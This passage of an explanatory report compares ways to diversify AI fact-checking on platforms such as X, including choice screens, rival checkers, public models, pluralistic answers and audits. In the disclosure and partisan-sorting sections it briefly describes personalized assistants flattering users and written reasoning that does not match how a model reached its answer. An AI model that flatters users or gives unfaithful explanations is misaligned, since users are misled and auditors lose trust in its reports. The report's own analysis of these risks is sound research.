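Choice screens are cheap. The cost ranges in the CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), the first version of the plan, add up to £20–55 million over five years, mostly the value of the time people would spend reading the screens. But the CMA's aim is informed choice rather than switching, so the plan could meet that aim even if almost everyone stayed with Google.

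The rules for the list also matter. If more than 12 services qualified, five would get their places by popularity and the rest at random. The search company DuckDuckGo says its selection rate in France tripled after it reached the top five (EconoTimes, *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens*, 2026). OpenAI objects that Google would judge applications from its own competitors.

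A choice screen mainly reduces the danger of capture, since people who distrust an owner can leave easily. It does little about shared error unless many people switch, and someone who replaces Google with ChatGPT still reads one model's answer. It could also weaken other sources. The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, argues that AI assistants send very few readers to news sites and that listing them on the screen could move people toward services that ignore publishers' instructions about copying.

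The British plan would not affect Grok on X. X could offer something similar by asking users which model should answer when they want a post checked.

### Rival checkers inside a platform

In 2020 Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and several colleagues proposed that large platforms open themselves to "middleware", software from independent companies that ranks, filters or labels what users see. Each user would pick a provider, and the platform would have to give that provider access. Fukuyama and his colleagues compared a platform's power over public debate to a loaded gun on a table. They argued that even if people trust whoever is in the room not to pick it up, a democracy shouldn't depend on that trust.

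On X, a user could tag a neutral account, and X would send the post, its pictures and the surrounding thread to the checker the user had chosen. The checker might be another AI company, a newspaper or a charity such as Full Fact with a model that searches its archive. X would display the reply without editing it.

This version has the same weakness as a choice screen. If 95 percent of users keep Grok, an error in Grok still reaches 95 percent of those who ask. X could avoid this by showing another company's verdict beside Grok's whenever a post became popular enough. Different companies' models share many errors, so the second verdict would miss some of Grok's mistakes, but readers would see the disagreements without looking for them. X could also pick the second checker at random each time, so that a propagandist would have to mislead several models to be confident of succeeding.

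Bluesky, a smaller social network, shows that the basic technology works. Since 2024 its users have been able to subscribe to independent services that label posts, and to choose whether to hide labeled posts. But Bluesky designed its network for this, while X would have to give up some control over a profitable product.

X already gives rivals some access, since Perplexity's bot answers questions in threads there. But access alone isn't enough, as X's own AI writer came to dominate Community Notes even though outside developers could compete with it. Rival checkers would need to receive posts as quickly as Grok does, search X on the same terms and appear just as prominently.

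In 2021 the legal scholar Daphne Keller, also at Stanford, raised four practical problems with middleware. Platforms might struggle to share so much data quickly, and nobody had explained how the providers would make money. Many companies would each have to pay people to review the same posts. Users' friends might not want an outside company to read what they had written.

AI has made some of this easier. If a check costs five cents, answering the roughly 8,000 requests a day that Grok received in early 2026 would cost $146,000 a year, about as much as employing one or two reporters. Privacy matters less when the post is already public. Funding is still a problem, though, because the expensive part is the reporting that the checks rely on. A platform could share revenue with the checkers, but paying them per answer would give them more reason to answer quickly than to investigate.

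### Publicly funded models

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for a "public option" in AI, a model that a public body builds for everyone to use. Switzerland showed that this is possible in September 2025, when two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and run.

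The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and roughly 40 percent of the text was not in English. They left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if it was gathered before the request. They also published the training code and documented the data, which the leading commercial companies don't do.

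A platform could offer Apertus as one of several checkers, but would have to add a good search tool because the trained model alone contains no information about the day's news.

Public ownership removes a private owner's influence but lets a government exert its own. China's rules for chatbots are an extreme example of government influence. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and democracies often protect them with independent boards and funding that ministers can't easily cut. If the model is also open, testers could check whether a later version had started to favor the government by running the old one on the same questions, and another organization could continue from the old version. Outsiders can do this with Grok only if xAI lets them.

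It is less clear whether a public model would make different mistakes. Apertus was trained on more non-English text than most models, which might help with claims from places that English-language sources cover badly. But like commercial models, it was trained on text from the public web, so it may share many of their errors.

The biggest drawback is quality. When Apertus came out, it was well behind the best commercial models, and keeping up would require new public money for each generation. A platform that made a weak public model its default would give users more wrong answers, so such a model makes more sense as a second opinion.

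Governments might get more for their money by paying for sources instead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and heritage organizations would maintain them, and any model could use them. This would directly counter the weakening of other sources, though a collection of established knowledge wouldn't help much in checking a video posted an hour ago.

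### Several viewpoints from one model

The proposals so far aim at external pluralism, or variety between separately controlled sources. Internal pluralism means variety of views within one source, as when a broadcaster gives airtime to several parties. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways a single AI model could provide this variety.

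Suppose 60 percent of a city's residents want to ban cars from the center and 40 percent don't. Someone asks a model whether the ban is a good idea.

- With Overton pluralism, the model gives one answer that covers the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
- With steerable pluralism, the model answers from a viewpoint that the user selects, such as that of a shopkeeper or a cyclist.
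- With distributional pluralism, the model matches the spread of views in the population. Over many conversations, it supports the ban in 60 percent of its answers and opposes it in 40 percent.

Overton pluralism suits a public reply on X best because everyone who reads the thread sees the same range of views. Steerable pluralism would work better in a private chat. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but would be odd in a fact-checker, since each user would get one side and might not know that someone else had received the other.

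Ordinary training may push models away from this variety. Sorensen and his colleagues compared several models before and after the training that makes them helpful and safe, and found that the trained versions generally matched the spread of human survey answers less well. Marchal and colleagues describe steering models toward a range of acceptable views as promising, but say the problem is far from solved. They also note concerns that combining people's preferences could silence minorities when many people rely on the same model.

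Internal pluralism requires little beyond longer answers, and it could slow the narrowing of what people read. But it offers almost no protection against capture, because the same owner still decides which views count as reasonable and can remove one for everybody by changing a prompt. It also wouldn't correct a factual error shared by all the views, since a model that is wrong about a number can present five opinions that all rely on that number.

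### Disclosure and outside audit

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose several ways to make AI systems easier to check, including an audit trail for each answer. On request, the model would list its evidence and tools, explain how it chose its sources and describe what would change its conclusion. For the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, the trail might include the earliest copy the model found, the Community Note it relied on, and a note that footage of the same damage from a second camera would be a reason to reconsider. A reader could then check the verdict without redoing all the research.

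They also want each AI system to carry a secure digital credential that names its developer, model version and main training data. Public logs would record important model updates, and companies would retract outputs that proved false. Retractions could matter a great deal on X, where a wrong reply can stay in a thread long after the model stops making the mistake. X could add a correction to the old reply and notify the person who asked.

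In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated search results. Rijo reports that the main obligations were due to start on December 3. The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) also proposed that Google explain more about how it ranks results, including in AI Overviews. Clear links help readers check an answer and may bring publishers some visits, though people rarely click on them in AI summaries.

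Voluntary disclosure of prompts has proved unreliable, as the gaps in xAI's public copy of Grok's instructions showed. One remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a text that changes if even one letter of the text changes. A company could publish the fingerprint of each new prompt when it takes effect and release the prompt later. Anyone could then recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company had released the original text.

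An auditor with inside access would still have to confirm that the bot had used that prompt. The auditor could also keep old versions of the model and list the websites that the search tool excludes. With this access, the auditor could test for a slant by running 1,100 claims through an old version and a new one. That can be enough to reveal a three-point slant, and at five cents a check it would cost only $110.

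The difficulty is getting companies to cooperate, and a legal duty doesn't guarantee quick results. European law already requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits and to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access, more than two years after X became subject to these rules.

Disclosure also poses risks for users. If companies publish exactly which sources a model trusts, propagandists will know which sites to imitate. Giving the full list only to auditors would reduce this risk. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs of who created and changed each piece of content could help governments monitor people.

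They add that long explanations don't always help readers, who may ignore them or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. The explanation may also be false, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. A list of sources is safer in this respect, since readers can open the pages.

Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two AI systems disagree, a third could examine their records and settle the dispute. This might catch a missing source or a misread date. But it would be a poor final safeguard, because the third model may make the same error as one of the other two and decide in its favor. Disputes about important claims should go to people who can call a witness or request a document.

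### Would people pick the model that flatters them?

The main objection to offering a choice is that people will pick a checker that agrees with them, and there is some evidence for this. Grok's fact-checks on X draw more Republicans than Democrats, and Perplexity's draw more Democrats. A 2023 study of Google Search in *Nature*, by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, similarly found that Americans visited news sites that were more partisan than those in their search results, so their own choices added to the partisanship.

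But people who pick a bot for its reputation don't always get flattering answers, since Grok was harder on posts from Republican-leaning accounts in 2025. That could change if companies competed for partisan users. In the search experiment, people hardly reacted when Bing's results got worse, which suggests that companies would gain little by competing on accuracy. Companies might attract more users by agreeing with them.

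Suppose a platform's users belong to two equal camps and all use one model, which is wrong on 10 percent of claims. Then each camp switches to its own model. Both new models are also wrong on 10 percent of claims, but each errs only in its own camp's favor, so they are never wrong about the same claim. Every user gets as many wrong answers as before. Each wrong answer now reaches only half of the users, but the camps disagree about 20 percent of claims instead of none. Users within each camp still get the same wrong answers as each other, and those answers now confirm what they already wanted to believe.

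Splitting the public between two partisan checkers is worse when the camps are unequal. If one camp has 55 percent of users, its model misleads a majority on 10 percent of claims, as often as the single model did. The split then adds conflict without protecting against widespread error.

Keeping one default model doesn't solve this problem either. Marchal and colleagues warn that a personalized assistant may flatter people or shield them from unfamiliar views, and X already personalizes Grok for users who don't opt out. One company could give each camp the answers its members like, even if nobody chose a partisan bot.

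The inertia that limits choice screens also limits sorting, because people who never switch checkers can't sort themselves. A platform could reduce the remaining risk by assigning the second checker instead of letting users choose it. It could also require every checker on its list to pass a regular accuracy test with secret questions, including some about claims that embarrass each party. An independent body would have to write the test, because the platform could otherwise use it to exclude critics.

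### When should answers differ?

People can agree on all the facts about banning cars from a city center and still disagree about the ban, because they value quiet streets and easy parking differently. A good answer about the ban sets out several positions. But a question about the date of an election has one right answer, and every checker should give it. Several checkers are still useful for such facts, because a disagreement between them reveals a mistake.

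A model that treats questions of fact like questions of value can do harm. If a quarter of the public believes a false rumor, a model built to match the distribution of public opinion would confirm the rumor to a quarter of the people who asked. Presenting "both sides" would be less harmful, but it would still make a settled question look open.

Some factual questions stay open for a while. In the first hour after an explosion, for example, outsiders may not know who caused it. It would be better for an AI model to say which explanations fit the evidence so far and what would settle the question than to present each government's account as a viewpoint, which would suggest that the answer depends on one's politics.

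Marchal and colleagues want tests of whether models can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which they say current models often confuse. A model should also recognize a scientific consensus when a vocal fringe disputes it. The researchers suggest that if someone wants to explore the flat-Earth theory, the model could add the relevant context and leave the user in control.

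Many posts combine factual claims with judgments, which need different kinds of answer. If a post says "the mayor's reckless bike lanes doubled accidents," a checker can verify whether accidents doubled, but it should leave "reckless" to the reader. Whoever decides which claims are factual also has power, however. An owner could protect a friend by labeling an awkward fact as a matter of opinion, so auditors should check which claims a model treats as contested, as well as which ones it calls false.

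### The proposals compared

The table gives a rough judgment of how each proposal would affect the four dangers.

| Proposal | Shared error | Outside manipulation | Capture | Weakening of other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice screens | Small reduction, since few people switch | Small reduction | Some reduction, since users can leave | Could get worse if assistants send publishers fewer readers |
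| Rival checkers inside a platform | Some reduction if everyone sees a second verdict | Some reduction if checkers use different sources | Large reduction if the platform can't restrict access | Some reduction if newsrooms and charities earn money as checkers |
| Publicly funded models | Uncertain, as errors may overlap with other models' | Little effect | Less private control, but more risk from governments | Large reduction only if the money also pays for sources |
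| Several viewpoints from one model | Little effect on factual errors | Little effect | Little effect, since the owner sets the range of views | Small reduction if answers link to less-known sources |
| Disclosure and outside audit | Faster discovery and correction | Mixed, since it exposes planted pages but can help attackers | Large reduction if auditors have inside access | Small reduction through clear links |
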